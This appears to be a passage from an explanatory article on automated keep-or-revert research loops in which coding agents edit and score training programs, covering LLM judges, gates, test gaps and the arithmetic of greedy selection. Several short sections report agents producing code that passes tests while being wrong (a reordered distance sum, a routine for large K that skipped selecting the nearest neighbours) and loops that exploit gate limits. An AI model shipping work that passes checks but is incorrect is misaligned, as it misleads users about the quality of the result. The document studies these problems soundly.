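Ji and Ding used the logs to make 296 pairs of changes. Both changes in a pair started from the same version of the same code, but only one improved the score. They asked a language model to judge which one, giving it each change's description, rationale and implementation plan but not the results. Because such judges tend to favour the first option, they showed it each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted a verdict only if both answers agreed. These verdicts were right 79.5% of the time, averaged over three judge models, compared with 50% for guessing.

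That figure slightly overstates how well the method would work in practice. Every pair contained one change that worked, but in a real run all the proposed changes may be bad. A separate language model also wrote the reasons afterwards, without knowing the outcomes, so the judge may have had better explanations than a working agent would provide.

The bigger problem was that the judge became less accurate later in the runs. Ji and Ding added 70 pairs in which both changes had helped, and the judge had to pick the larger gain. Across all 366 pairs, 82.8% of its verdicts were right early in a run, but only 56.9% were right once the code had accumulated three or more successful changes. Yet it reached a verdict more often on late pairs (85%) than on early ones (76%). Late decisions may be harder because the obvious improvements have already been made, but the logs aren't enough to separate this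 effect from a weakness in the judge.

Giving the judge a record of past attempts restored most of its accuracy, and the form of the record mattered. These are the results for the late pairs:

| What the judge saw of earlier attempts | Pairs with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 56.9% |
| The full history | 80% | 70.8% |
| The model's own reflections | 90% | 74.1% |
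| A summary | 78% | 80.9% |
| Only similar attempts, with their outcomes | 77% | 83.5% |

The full history contained everything in the last row but gave much worse results, apparently because the judge had trouble finding the relevant cases in a long list. Adding recorded reasons for the failures also lowered accuracy, from 83.5% to 80.6%, perhaps because a model's explanation of a failure may well be wrong.

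Ji and Ding then tested the method in complete loops, using 4,000 training runs in total. On nanochat, they compared four versions, each with 100 thirty-minute experiments and five repetitions. The ordinary loop improved its score by 7.1% on average. Proposing several ideas and running the first gave 6.9%, so generating more ideas did not help without a way to choose among them. Letting the judge choose raised the improvement to 8.4%, and adding the record of similar attempts raised it to 10.7%.

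Much of the method's early lead on nanochat came from one change, a smaller batch, which the agent proposed sooner because it had a wider choice of ideas. The method also outperformed the ordinary loop on two other tasks where no single change dominated. It raised image-classification accuracy by 2.85%, compared with 2.10%, and cut forecasting error by 54.0%, compared with 40.1%. It reached the ordinary loop's final level after 54 and 63 experiments instead of 100.

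The count of training runs doesn't include the calls to the judge. Five ideas make ten pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 20 calls. That is probably worthwhile before a thirty-minute training run, but when a test takes two seconds, it is better to test all five ideas.

A record of failures is most useful as evidence about particular changes, not as a list of banned topics. In one of Ji and Ding's runs, lowering weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, but raising it helped three times in a row, up to 0.35. An agent that had ruled out weight decay would have missed all three gains. Of the changes the method kept, 87% belonged to families of changes that had also produced failures.

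### Is it just hyperparameter tuning?

A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate or the batch size. Engineers have had software to tune these settings for years, and many of the changes that autoresearch found in its first runs were adjustments to them. In March 2026 a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that most of the autoresearch trend "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Kahn reports that others thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the wider field of automating machine-learning design.

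Karpathy called the tuning criticism "wrong and short-sighted" on Hacker News, arguing that the agent learns as it goes, can use tools and can change the code in any way. He told the AutoML critics that neural architecture search, an older way of designing networks automatically, was "totally useless by comparison". But he conceded that without more specific instructions, the loop seems to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning", and said he had briefly considered calling the project "autotune".

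Another user then said that the agent can in theory invent new techniques, but that a conventional tuner would have found most of its actual changes much faster.

Ferreira and colleagues tested nearly this claim, and their results mostly support the critics. On the same 24-hour budget as the agents, TPE tuned the 14 settings to an average best score of 0.9768 (lower is better). An agent free to edit the code reached 0.9814 with a 27-billion-parameter model, and conventional tuners reached a similar score about four times as fast. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent reached 0.9770, effectively tied with TPE because results varied by about 0.002 from run to run. The hybrid, Centaur, did best with Opus, at 0.9739. When a 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of Centaur's proposals instead of 30%, the score worsened to 0.9902.

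Two limitations of the test favour Karpathy's side. Before the tuners could start, somebody had to choose a sensible range for each of the 14 settings, but an agent that edits code does not need a list of settings and ranges. The agents in the test also had no tools, so they could not look anything up, while Karpathy's reply to the AutoML critics relies on an agent with internet access.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) compares two versions of an autoresearch loop, one free to change anything in the training script and one that could change only settings such as learning rates. On English text, the original script scored 1.153 bits per byte. Tuning the settings alone lowered that to 1.147, and the unrestricted agent reached 1.123, so by this measure 81% of the gain came from changes to the model's architecture. On SMILES, a notation that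 writes molecules as short strings of text, tuning alone did better, scoring 0.581 compared with 0.586 for the unrestricted agent. Wijaya argues that the default architecture was already good enough for such simple data, so experiments with new designs were wasted.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the line between tuning and architecture depends partly on definition. Wijaya counts the number of layers as architecture, but Ferreira and colleagues included it among the 14 settings they gave to their tuners. Wijaya also tried choosing the architecture at random, within fixed ranges for features such as depth and width. On English text, the agent did not make significantly better progress than random choice did, though with only three to five runs per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It still shows that architecture mattered on English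 text, but it doesn't show that finding a good one required a language model.

The best evidence for Karpathy's view is the second round of autoresearch on nanochat, which cut the time to reach GPT-2 level from 1.80 hours to 1.65, about 8%. Before it started, he changed program.md to tell the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent produced what he called "a bunch of tuning", but it also wrote and tested new architecture changes. Two that helped were a *smear gate*, which mixes some of the previous token's representation into the current one, and a new connection between layers called a *backout skip connection*. A tuner that adjusts existing settings could not have added either, because both required new code.

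Karpathy did not report how much of the 8% came from these additions and how much from the tuning. The agent also did not have to invent the ideas, because it could borrow them from a human project. One new line of instructions changed its behaviour.

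## How a change is tested and scored

Because scoring is the slow part of the cycle, a sensible loop runs the cheapest check first and stops at the first failure.

### From edit to number

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this order to three training programs. Before a candidate uses any GPU time, a script checks its syntax, which takes milliseconds. In one task, the script also checks file size. The candidate then trains under a time limit, and code that the agents cannot edit measures the score.

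Several agents worked in parallel, each on one part of the program, such as the optimizer or the loss function. They could build on older versions as well as the best one, so this was looser than a strict keep-or-revert loop. But a candidate still had to beat the best score so far to count as an improvement.

Parameter Golf is an OpenAI contest to fit the best possible language model into a small file. NanoChat-D12 is the 12-layer version of nanochat. Airbench96 is a program that trains a small image classifier as fast as possible.

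| Task | Score | Main limits | Start | Best | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | bits per byte (lower is better) | 16 MB file, 10 minutes of training, 10 minutes of scoring | 1.0810 | 1.0722 (−0.81%) | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE (higher is better) | 90 minutes of training | 0.1618 | 0.2244 (+38.7%) | 200 | 5 |
| Airbench96 | training time in seconds (lower is better) | at least 96% accuracy | 26.36 | 25.15 (−4.59%) | 97 | 4 |

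Of the 1,197 trials, 45 (3.8%) improved the score, and 592 (49%) ran properly and met every limit but were no better than the incumbent. Nearly all of the other 560 (47%) crashed or missed a gate. The image classifier had by far the strictest gate in practice. 81 of its 97 trials fell short of 96% accuracy, as might be expected when the easiest way to train faster is to train less.

A failed trial can still be useful if the agent learns exactly why it failed. In Parameter Golf, one candidate improved the score but its file was 2,056 bytes too large. A later candidate kept the idea, saved the bytes elsewhere and passed. Ning and colleagues ran 200 Parameter Golf trials in which the agents could not see the log of earlier results. In that run, 61.5% of trials exceeded the time limit for scoring, compared with 19.0% when the agents had the log, and the agents found 3 improvements instead of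 16.

Candidates for the image classifier passed or failed the 96% accuracy gate by very small margins. One trained in 25.165 seconds but reached only 95.956% accuracy, short by about four images in 10,000. A later one kept the same settings but raised the learning rate to its peak sooner. It trained in 25.146 seconds and reached 96.008%, passing by less than one image in 10,000. Both figures are averages over ten runs, but with a margin that small, chance may have decided which candidate passed.

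In a large software project, the test suite can be the slow part. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system that speeds up existing code, uses a record of which tests run which lines to select only the tests that a change could affect. This cut the number of tests by 47% to 99%, depending on the project. A slow pass-or-fail check can also run after scoring. *ISO-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can speed up the software that runs language models, measures speed, then checks the model's accuracy only for the changes that made the software faster.

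### Why a loop needs both gates and a score

A gate decides whether a candidate is acceptable at all, and the score ranks the acceptable ones. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, write this as a constrained optimisation problem. Their benchmark for automated research systems builds on Karpathy's repository. For a program $p$, let $T(p)$ be the quantity to reduce, $L(p)$ the validation bits per byte and $R(p)$ the resources used. The task is then to

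$$\text{minimise } T(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(p) < \tau \ \text{ and } \ R(p) < b,$$

where $\tau$ and $b$ are fixed limits.

The same measurement can be a gate or a score. In autoresearch, bits per byte is the score. In one of Chen and colleagues' nine tasks, the score is the number of parameters in the model (fewer is better), and bits per byte is a gate set at 1.05, slightly worse than the starting program's result. A candidate gets no credit for doing better than a gate requires, so the loop tends to let the gated measurement worsen toward the limit when that improves the score.

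Chen and colleagues measured this by moving the gate. Their simple loop keeps one program and adopts a change only if it is an improvement and passes the gates. The starting model had 50.3 million parameters.

| Gate on bits per byte | Parameters in the best model | Its bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.02 | 26.5 million | 1.0195 |
| below 1.05 | 18.9 million | 1.0497 |
| below 2.0 | 0.7 million | 1.9963 |

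Each time, the winner was only just good enough. A user should therefore set a gate at the lowest quality they would accept, because that is roughly what they will get.

A pass/fail gate alone cannot tell good candidates from barely acceptable ones. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares bug fixes that all passed their tests. In one case, three fixes for the same bug differed more than twofold in running speed. Ranking the language models by how fast their fixes ran nearly reversed their ranking by the number of bugs fixed.

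Agents often propose speed-ups that nobody has measured. An ordinary test suite can show that a change broke nothing, but it can't show that the code became faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,259 changes in which coding agents tried to fix performance problems. The agents changed a test in 37% of them, but included a performance test or a benchmark in only 11%.

### A faster program with wrong answers

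The opposite problem, a good score with a gate that misses errors, happened twice to Ju. The first case was the neighbour search that Claude Code had made 100 milliseconds faster, which passed the tests although it added up distances in a different order.

A computer rounds after every step of a sum, so the order of the numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. It computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. With a cut-off of 100.5, the point counts as a neighbour only when the sum is done in the first order. Ju's program kept more digits, so the order mattered only for pairs very close to the radius.

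Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repaired the program so that it uses the fast calculation only to rule out points that are clearly too far away, and computes the remaining distances in the original order. The repair lost 7.5 of the 100 milliseconds gained. The finished library returns exactly the 9,279,672 pairs in the reference result. A complete call takes 299.6 milliseconds, compared with 473.0 for the original library, and peak memory fell from 3.08 to 2.06 GiB.

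The second error came from a gap in the tests. The program can return at most $K$ neighbours per point, and if there are more, it must choose the nearest. The tests tried values of $K$ up to 64, but the physics data used 1,000. In the independent second run, Claude Code wrote a faster routine for $K \geq 256$ that left out the code for choosing the nearest, and no test ran that routine. The 207.3-millisecond version is still correct on the physics data, because no point there has as many as 1,000 neighbours, but it can return the wrong ones on denser data.

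Gaps like this are common even in carefully built test suites. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 bug fixes, written by three AI systems, that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports. Running all the tests that the projects' developers had written showed that 68 fixes (7.8%) were wrong. Automatically generated tests then compared each fix with the human-written one and flagged 260 that behaved differently, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. A difference is not always an error. Reviewers who examined 77 of the flagged fixes judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

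A missed error does more damage in a keep-or-revert loop than in a single bug fix, because every later candidate, even a correct one, has to beat a score that depended on the error.

### *TDAD*'s loop and its ten tasks

*TDAD* gives coding agents a map from each source file to the tests that depend on it, so an agent can check those tests before it submits a fix. On 100 bug-fixing tasks, the agent broke 6.08% of previously passing tests. Adding the map and a short set of instructions cut this to 1.82%, while telling the agent to write tests first, without a map, raised it to 9.94%.

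A keep-or-revert loop then improved the tool. In each round, Claude Code made one change to the tool. If the unit tests passed, a much smaller model used the changed tool on a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The design allows 5 to 25 tasks, and the published run used 10. The score was the share of tasks resolved. The loop kept 4 of 15 changes, and the resolution rate rose from 12% to 60%.

Most of the gain came in the first round, when the agent cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20 and the rate reached 50%. Saving the map as a plain text file in round 5 raised it to 60%. The other two changes left it at 60%, and the loop kept them under its rule for ties. With ten tasks there are only eleven possible scores, so many small improvements will look like ties, and a rule that discarded ties would lose them. Slightly harmful changes will also look like ties and be kept, but the loop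 has some protection against this. If a later candidate scores below the best result, the loop restores the last version that raised the score, which removes any tied changes made since then.

The rise from 12% to 60% is uncertain because six successes in ten tasks are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The "before" and "after" figures also probably come from different sets of tasks, since a success rate on ten tasks must be a multiple of 10%. The 12% would fit 3 out of 25.

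On a separate set of 25 tasks, the agent resolved 6 without the tool (24%) and 8 with the improved version (32%). If the 12% comes from those same 25 tasks, the original tool made the agent worse, and much of the loop's gain came from undoing that damage. Shortening the instructions was probably a real improvement, because the effect was large and the model was small. The evidence for the later changes is very weak.

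### Protecting behaviour that a change does not target

When several tasks share code, an edit that helps one of them can break another. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, faced this problem with a library for controlling a two-armed robot in simulation. Coding agents wrote the entire library, which served 42 tasks and supplied about 83% of the code that a new task ran.

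Hu and colleagues have the agents add new behaviour as an option that is off by default. For example, the robot normally lifts an object straight up, but one task needed a diagonal lift near the wall of a basket. The agent added a setting for lift direction, with straight up as the default, and only the basket task uses it.

The rule behind this is a *compatibility condition*. Let $\theta$ be the current code and $\delta$ the addition. Let $B_i(\theta, o)$ be the complete record of what the program does on task $i$ when it receives the observations $o$, such as camera images. Every task that does not use the new option must then satisfy

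$$B_i(\theta + \delta, o) = B_i(\theta, o) \quad \text{for all } o \in O_{\text{test}},$$

where $O_{\text{test}}$ is the set of cases in the unit tests. The condition is stricter than an ordinary test suite, because the old tasks have to run in exactly the same way and not merely succeed.

Before any simulation, two quick checks on an ordinary processor confirm that the code reaches each stage of the task the change is meant to help and that the robot can make the movements without a collision. The loop then accepts the change only if the number of successful attempts at that task rises by at least a set margin, which Hu and colleagues chose to exceed the variation between repeated runs.

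The compatibility condition covers only the cases in the unit tests, so it could miss an effect outside them, just as Ju's tests missed the routine for large $K$. It also rules out some good changes. A repair to a function that every task uses would violate the condition if it changed how the old tasks run, even if they all ran better. Hu and colleagues' library succeeded in 70.24% of attempts, compared with 31.38% for the best earlier system, but that result doesn't separate this rule's contribution from that of the rest of the design.

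### What a fixed time budget measures

Training could go on almost indefinitely, so a loop needs a rule for when to stop each run and score the model. A fixed time limit, such as Karpathy's five minutes, prevents a larger model from scoring better just because it trained for longer.

But a time limit rewards speed as well as learning. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on nanochat with the same five-minute limit and found seven improvements. Some of these fit more training steps into the five minutes. Such changes help if the final model will also be trained under a time limit, but they may help little on a machine with a different bottleneck.

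SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud GPUs, gave an autoresearch agent 13 H100 GPUs and 3 faster H200s. The same code scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on an H200 because it completed about 9% more training steps in five minutes. No phase after the first 200 or so of about 910 experiments improved the score by that much. Over the whole session, the score fell from 1.003 to 0.974. If the first score came from an H100 and the last from an H200, the hardware accounted for about a sixth of the improvement.

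The ranking of changes sometimes differed between the H100s and H200s too, so correcting every score by 0.005 would not have solved the problem. On the H100s, letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its peak by the end of training sometimes scored better than letting it fall to 5%, but on the H200s it always scored worse. The agent noticed the difference without being told and began to screen ideas on the H100s, then retest the best two or three on an H200.

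The 38.7% gain on NanoChat-D12 also depended on the machine. Most layers of the starting program used a form of attention that looks only at nearby text, and this ran through slow code on Ning and colleagues' GPUs. An agent switched every layer to full-length attention, which had a fast routine. That change raised CORE only from 0.1618 to 0.1695, but it saved a lot of time, which later candidates used to train on more text, and CORE reached 0.2241. The gain would probably have been much smaller on a machine that already ran the original attention quickly.

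For the same reason, the baseline has to be measured on the same machine and by the same procedure as the candidates. The unmodified image classifier takes 27.30 seconds when timed by its author's method and 26.36 seconds when timed by Ning and colleagues' method. If the agents' result had been compared with the published 27.30 seconds, their 4.6% gain would have looked like 7.9%.

### Do gains from short runs last?

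Some changes help early in training and hurt later, or the reverse. A common example is *warmup*, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with many combinations of warmup and peak learning rate. At high peak rates, a longer warmup often gave worse results at first and better ones later. For a model with 100 million parameters trained for 128,000 steps, the best warmup they tested lasted 50,000 steps, or 39% of the run, and a loop that stopped each run early would have rejected it.

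Tests on small models can mislead in a similar way. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses more than 20,000 training runs to test whether small models rank sets of training data in the same order as large ones. The rank correlation (1 means the same order) was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower ones. Small tests can therefore be useful, but the settings that give a small model its best score are not necessarily the ones that best predict a large model's ranking.

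Chen and colleagues tested directly whether programs that win short training runs stay ahead in longer ones. They took six programs that had won searches with ten-minute training runs and trained each from scratch for an hour, alongside the program that the searches had started from. Two had won searches for the shortest training time, two for the least training text and two for the fewest updates. The four winners from the time and text searches led the starting program until between 42 and 51 minutes into the run. After an hour, all six were behind, scoring from 0.9365 to 0.9765 bits per byte (lower is better), while the starting program scored 0.9295.

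The main cause seems to be the learning-rate schedule. In one winning program, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning, and its score was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes. The searches had fitted the schedules to short runs, and Chen and colleagues did not adjust them for the longer ones. The other ideas in those programs might have done better with a suitable schedule.

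Those ideas were useful in a second test. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries from all their searches. The agent could select, change and combine them, and this time each candidate trained for an hour. The best result was 0.9112, about 2% better than the starting program's 0.9295, with a model of the same size. Some of that gain may come from the new search and not from the library. Still, Karpathy's agent also found changes on a 12-layer model that helped a 24-layer one. Together, these results suggest that ideas from small experiments often work in a larger setting if somebody adapts them, and that copying over a finished program unchanged is less likely to work.

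Longer trials would avoid some of these problems, but fewer candidates fit in the same compute budget. With 20 GPU-hours for training, Chen and colleagues could test 60 candidates for 20 minutes each or 12 for 100 minutes each. When the score was the number of parameters and the quality gate was loose, the 20-minute trials produced the smallest model, while longer trials produced larger models that predicted text better.

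Short runs can also be used to measure how the best setting changes with the length of training. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to results from the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose the warmup for 128,000 steps. The final loss averaged 0.0026 above that of the best warmup they had tested, compared with 0.0136 for a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps. This works for a numerical setting that varies smoothly, but a new piece of code has no such curve to extend, so it must be tested in a long run to find out whether it still helps.

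## Why keeping only improvements produces progress

Suppose that higher scores are better and that the same code always gets the same score. Real scores often vary from run to run, so a loop can keep a change that scored higher only by chance. Without that variation, a few lines of arithmetic show why the loop makes progress even when most proposals are bad.

### A score that cannot fall

Let $S_t$ be the incumbent's score after $t$ trials and $C_t$ the score of the candidate in trial $t$. Under the greedy rule,

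$$S_t = \max(S_{t-1},\, C_t) \ge S_{t-1}.$$

If every trial keeps whichever of the incumbent and the candidate scores higher, the incumbent's score after trial $t$ is $S_t = \max(S_0, C_1, \dots, C_t)$, where $S_0$ is the starting score and $C_i$ is the score of candidate $i$. The incumbent is therefore always the best version tested so far, however good or bad the agent is. This also holds with gates, since a candidate that fails one can be given a score of minus infinity. Karpathy's simplicity rule slightly weakens this guarantee, because it lets the agent accept a slightly worse score in return for much shorter code.

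Keeping only improvements ensures that the score never gets worse, but it doesn't ensure progress. A loop that rejects every change also never makes the score worse. If none of the edits the agent would propose improves the current program, the score stays the same, even if it is far from the best possible score.

The guarantee also covers only the score. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a test of how code deteriorates when agents work on it over many rounds, measures two qualities that a speed or accuracy score doesn't capture. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's total complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It rises when an agent keeps adding logic to a function that is already hard to follow. *Verbosity* is the amount of duplicated or wasteful code. Either can get worse with every kept change while the score improves.

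The guarantee also does not carry over to a different test. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image classifier. On a ten-class image dataset, the agent turned off mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points, and the agent kept the change. On a 100-class dataset, with a larger model, turning mixup back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points.

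### The average gain from one trial

Suppose each change alters the program's score by a random amount $X$, normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. An agent that keeps every change gains $m$ per trial on average. If $m$ is negative, the program gets worse over time.

A keep-or-revert loop gains $X$ when $X$ is positive and nothing otherwise. Write $X = m + sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with density $\varphi$, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that $Z$ is below $z$. The loop keeps the change when $Z > -m/s$, which happens with probability $\Phi(m/s)$. This is the keep rate. The average gain per trial is

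$$E[\max(X, 0)] = \int_{-m/s}^{\infty} (m + sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = m\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right).$$

The first term is $m$ times the keep rate. The second follows because $z\varphi(z)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(z)$.

An agent whose changes are usually harmful might have $m = -1$ and $s = 1$. Then $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.159$ and $\varphi(-1) \approx 0.242$, so the gain is $-0.159 + 0.242 = 0.083$ per trial. Over 100 trials, keeping every change would lose 100 points, while keeping only the improvements would gain about 8. The table gives other cases, all with $s = 1$.

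| Mean effect of a change | Keep rate | Gain per trial, keeping everything | Gain per trial, keeping improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | +1 | +1.083 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | +0.399 |
| −1 | 16% | −1 | +0.083 |
| −2 | 2.3% | −2 | +0.0085 |
| −3 | 0.13% | −3 | +0.0004 |

The last column is always positive because undoing a failed change limits the loss to one trial. A change that ruins the program wastes the same five minutes as one that makes it slightly worse, while a good change stays in the code and benefits every later version. Selection therefore matters most for a poor agent. For an agent whose changes average +1, selection adds only 0.083 per trial to what the agent would have gained anyway.

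If the effects of the changes in Karpathy's two-day run were normally distributed, its keep rate of 2.9% would mean that the average change was about 1.9 standard deviations worse than no change. The loop would still gain about 0.011 standard deviations per trial.

A wider spread helps because the loop discards the extra bad results and keeps the extra good ones. With $m$ still at −1, doubling $s$ to 2 raises the gain from 0.083 to 0.396. Bolder edits widen the spread, but in practice they also tend to be worse on average. If $m$ doubles as well, to −2, the gain only doubles, to 0.167, and if $m$ falls much further, bolder edits gain less than the original ones. That may be why the models that searched best in Zhang and colleagues' study made small changes near solutions that already worked.

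The loop keeps or reverts each batch of edits as a whole, so harmful edits can cause good ones to be reverted with them. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) aims to solve this problem. In the normal model, suppose that the agent bundles five independent changes, each with $m = -1$ and $s = 1$, and that their effects add. The bundle has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, and it gains about 0.010 per trial, an eighth of the gain from testing one change at a time. Bundling increases the gain per trial when the agent's changes usually help. With $m = +1$, even a bundle of two gains 2.05 per trial, compared with 1.08 for a single change.

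One experiment comes close to measuring the contrast between the last two columns of the table. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Xiaomeng Li (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 repeatedly edit a short program that plans a route through 60 cities. The starting program always went to the nearest unvisited city. The score was the length of the starting program's route divided by the length of the new program's route, so the starting program scored 1 and higher was better. In 24 runs, the search accepted every edit that produced a working program, and the score averaged 0.852 over the second half of the runs. In six other runs, it accepted an edit only if the new program did better on 64 randomly chosen maps, and the score averaged 1.068 late in the runs. With the same model and instruction, routes became about 17% longer than the starting program's without selection and about 6% shorter with it.

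The comparison is not exact, because a sample of 64 maps gives a slightly noisy score. The runs without selection also had some protection, since they rejected programs that failed to run. In the normal model, an agent that keeps every change loses a point per trial forever, but real programs eventually stop getting worse because a very bad program is easy to improve.

On a second task, packing items into as few bins as possible, the average edit did little harm. The score rose from 0.943 to 0.944–0.947 without selection and to 0.953–0.955 with it. Selection clearly helped here too, but unlike on the first task, the score did not decline without it.

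### How gains add up

Each kept change is measured on top of all the earlier ones, so the kept gains always add up to the total improvement. For a running time, it is more natural to think in percentages, and these multiply. Karpathy's 20 changes cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If each had removed the same fraction $r$ of the remaining time, then

$$2.02 \times (1 - r)^{20} = 1.80, \qquad r = 1 - \left(\frac{1.80}{2.02}\right)^{1/20} \approx 0.00575,$$

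or about 0.6% each. The first change would have saved 42 seconds and the last 37. No single one of them would have been worth announcing, but together they saved 13 minutes per run.

With steps this small, multiplying and adding give almost the same answer. 20 times 0.575% is 11.5%, and the actual reduction was 10.9%. The difference is greater with larger steps. The four savings on nanochat's leaderboard up to that point (4.3%, 5.2%, 26.8% and 10.9%) add up to 47.2%, but the time fell by 40.8%, from 3.04 hours to 1.80.

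gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) calls Karpathy's 20 changes "additive", like discount coupons that can all be used together. On the model where the agent found them, this is partly a result of the method, because a change that did not help on top of the earlier ones would not have survived. The better evidence is that the whole set also helped a model twice as deep.

Whether two gains combine well depends on what the changes do. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, measured speed-ups for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. If one stage takes a share $\sigma$ of the total time and a change makes that stage $k$ times as fast, the change saves a fraction

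$$g = \sigma\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

of the total. Take a program that spends 60 ms in stage A and 40 ms in stage B. Doubling the speed of A saves 30 ms, and doubling the speed of B saves 20 ms, in either order. The milliseconds add. But B's saving is 20% of the original 100 ms and 29% of the 70 ms that remain after A has become faster, so the second change looks more valuable if it comes later. If both changes instead double the speed of A, the first saves 30 ms and the second only 15.

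Changes can also interfere with each other. Waseem and Hassan tested FastV, a method that speeds up a robot model by discarding half of the image data after the early layers. FastV uses the model's attention weights to choose what to discard. FlashAttention-2, a fast routine for computing attention, never stores those weights, so a model using FastV has to use a slower routine. FastV saved 21.4% compared with slow attention but only 6.9% compared with FlashAttention-2, which implies that FlashAttention-2 alone saves about 16%. If the two savings had compounded, they would have totaled about 34%, but a program with FastV saves only 21.4%.

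The reverse also happens, when one change has little effect until another is in place. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on speeding up scientific software. In a program based on QiboTN, a quantum-circuit simulator, one change gave 1.01 times the original speed by itself and 6.4 times once another change was present. With an exact score, a greedy loop would keep the first change for its 1% and gain the rest when the second was added. A loop that dismissed 1% as too small to count would lose the sixfold speed-up. Build and runtime settings can also determine how well code performs. In the same study, identical source code of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, ran at anywhere from 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline speed when only those settings changed. A change logged as a failure therefore failed against the incumbent at the time, and it may be worth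 trying again after the code around it has changed.

Gains can build up only if new candidates inherit the incumbent's strengths. In Xiaomeng Li's bin-packing runs, when the instruction was to rewrite the program, the new program's quality had almost no correlation with the old one's (0.13 for one model and −0.01 for another). Writing 300 fresh programs from the original and choosing the best one did slightly better than 150 rounds of building on the incumbent, using the same number of evaluations for each. When the instruction was to write an improved or alternative version, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.84, and building on the incumbent did better.

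If candidates did not build on earlier ones and each score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the $n$-th candidate would beat all the earlier ones with probability $1/n$. On average, 700 trials would then produce about seven record scores, counting the first. Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in 700 trials, as one would expect if its candidates built on earlier gains.

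### Diminishing returns

The average gain per trial is the keep rate times the average size of a kept gain, and both usually fall during a run. An agent can fix each obvious fault only once, and as these faults run out, the typical change becomes more harmful relative to the incumbent. This corresponds to moving down the table above, where each step shrinks the gain per trial by a larger factor than the last. Going from a mean of −1 to −2 cuts the gain to a tenth, and going from −2 to −3 cuts it to less than a twentieth of that.

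Safdar and Saadeldin's agent worked under a commit-or-discard rule, which they describe as equivalent to greedy hill climbing. Its first 42 experiments went as follows, with gains in percentage points of accuracy:

| Experiments | Kept | Average gain of a kept change | Gain per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 | 3.81 |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 | 0.035 |

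The last 29 experiments together added about one point. The fall in average gain per experiment, from 3.81 points to 0.035, exaggerates how quickly a loop slows down, because one change accounts for most of it. The first experiment added a feedforward layer, a standard component that the starting design lacked, to every attention block. That raised accuracy by 21.4 points, about 80% of the agent's total gain on this dataset. The other five early experiments gained an average of 0.29 points each, so without the first experiment the slowdown was about eightfold rather than a hundredfold. These results also come from a single run of one agent.

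The AutoSOTA logs that Ji and Ding analysed, which cover many tasks, show a similar pattern. The expected gain per trial, which is the share of changes that helped multiplied by their average gain, fell from about 2.5% in the first two iterations to 0.13% from the sixth on. Most of the drop came from smaller gains rather than a lower keep rate, so a loop can go on keeping changes at a healthy rate after it has nearly stopped improving.

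Gains also slowed in Ji and Ding's own runs of the ordinary loop. In image classification, the second 50 experiments added 0.3 of the 2.1 points gained, and in forecasting they added 4.1 of 40.1. Stopping either run halfway would have kept more than 85% of the improvement.

### Simulated annealing

When gains become rare, one possible reason is that the greedy rule itself blocks the way. Suppose the incumbent scores 10, and a redesign would reach 15, but the first step towards it lowers the score to 8. The greedy rule rejects that step every time. The classical answer is simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s named after the slow cooling of metal. It always accepts improvements, and if a candidate scores $d$ points less than the incumbent, it still accepts the candidate with probability

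$$p = e^{-d/T}.$$

The number $T$ is called the *temperature*. At $T = 2$, the search would accept the drop from 10 to 8 with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. At $T = 0.5$, the probability is below 2%.

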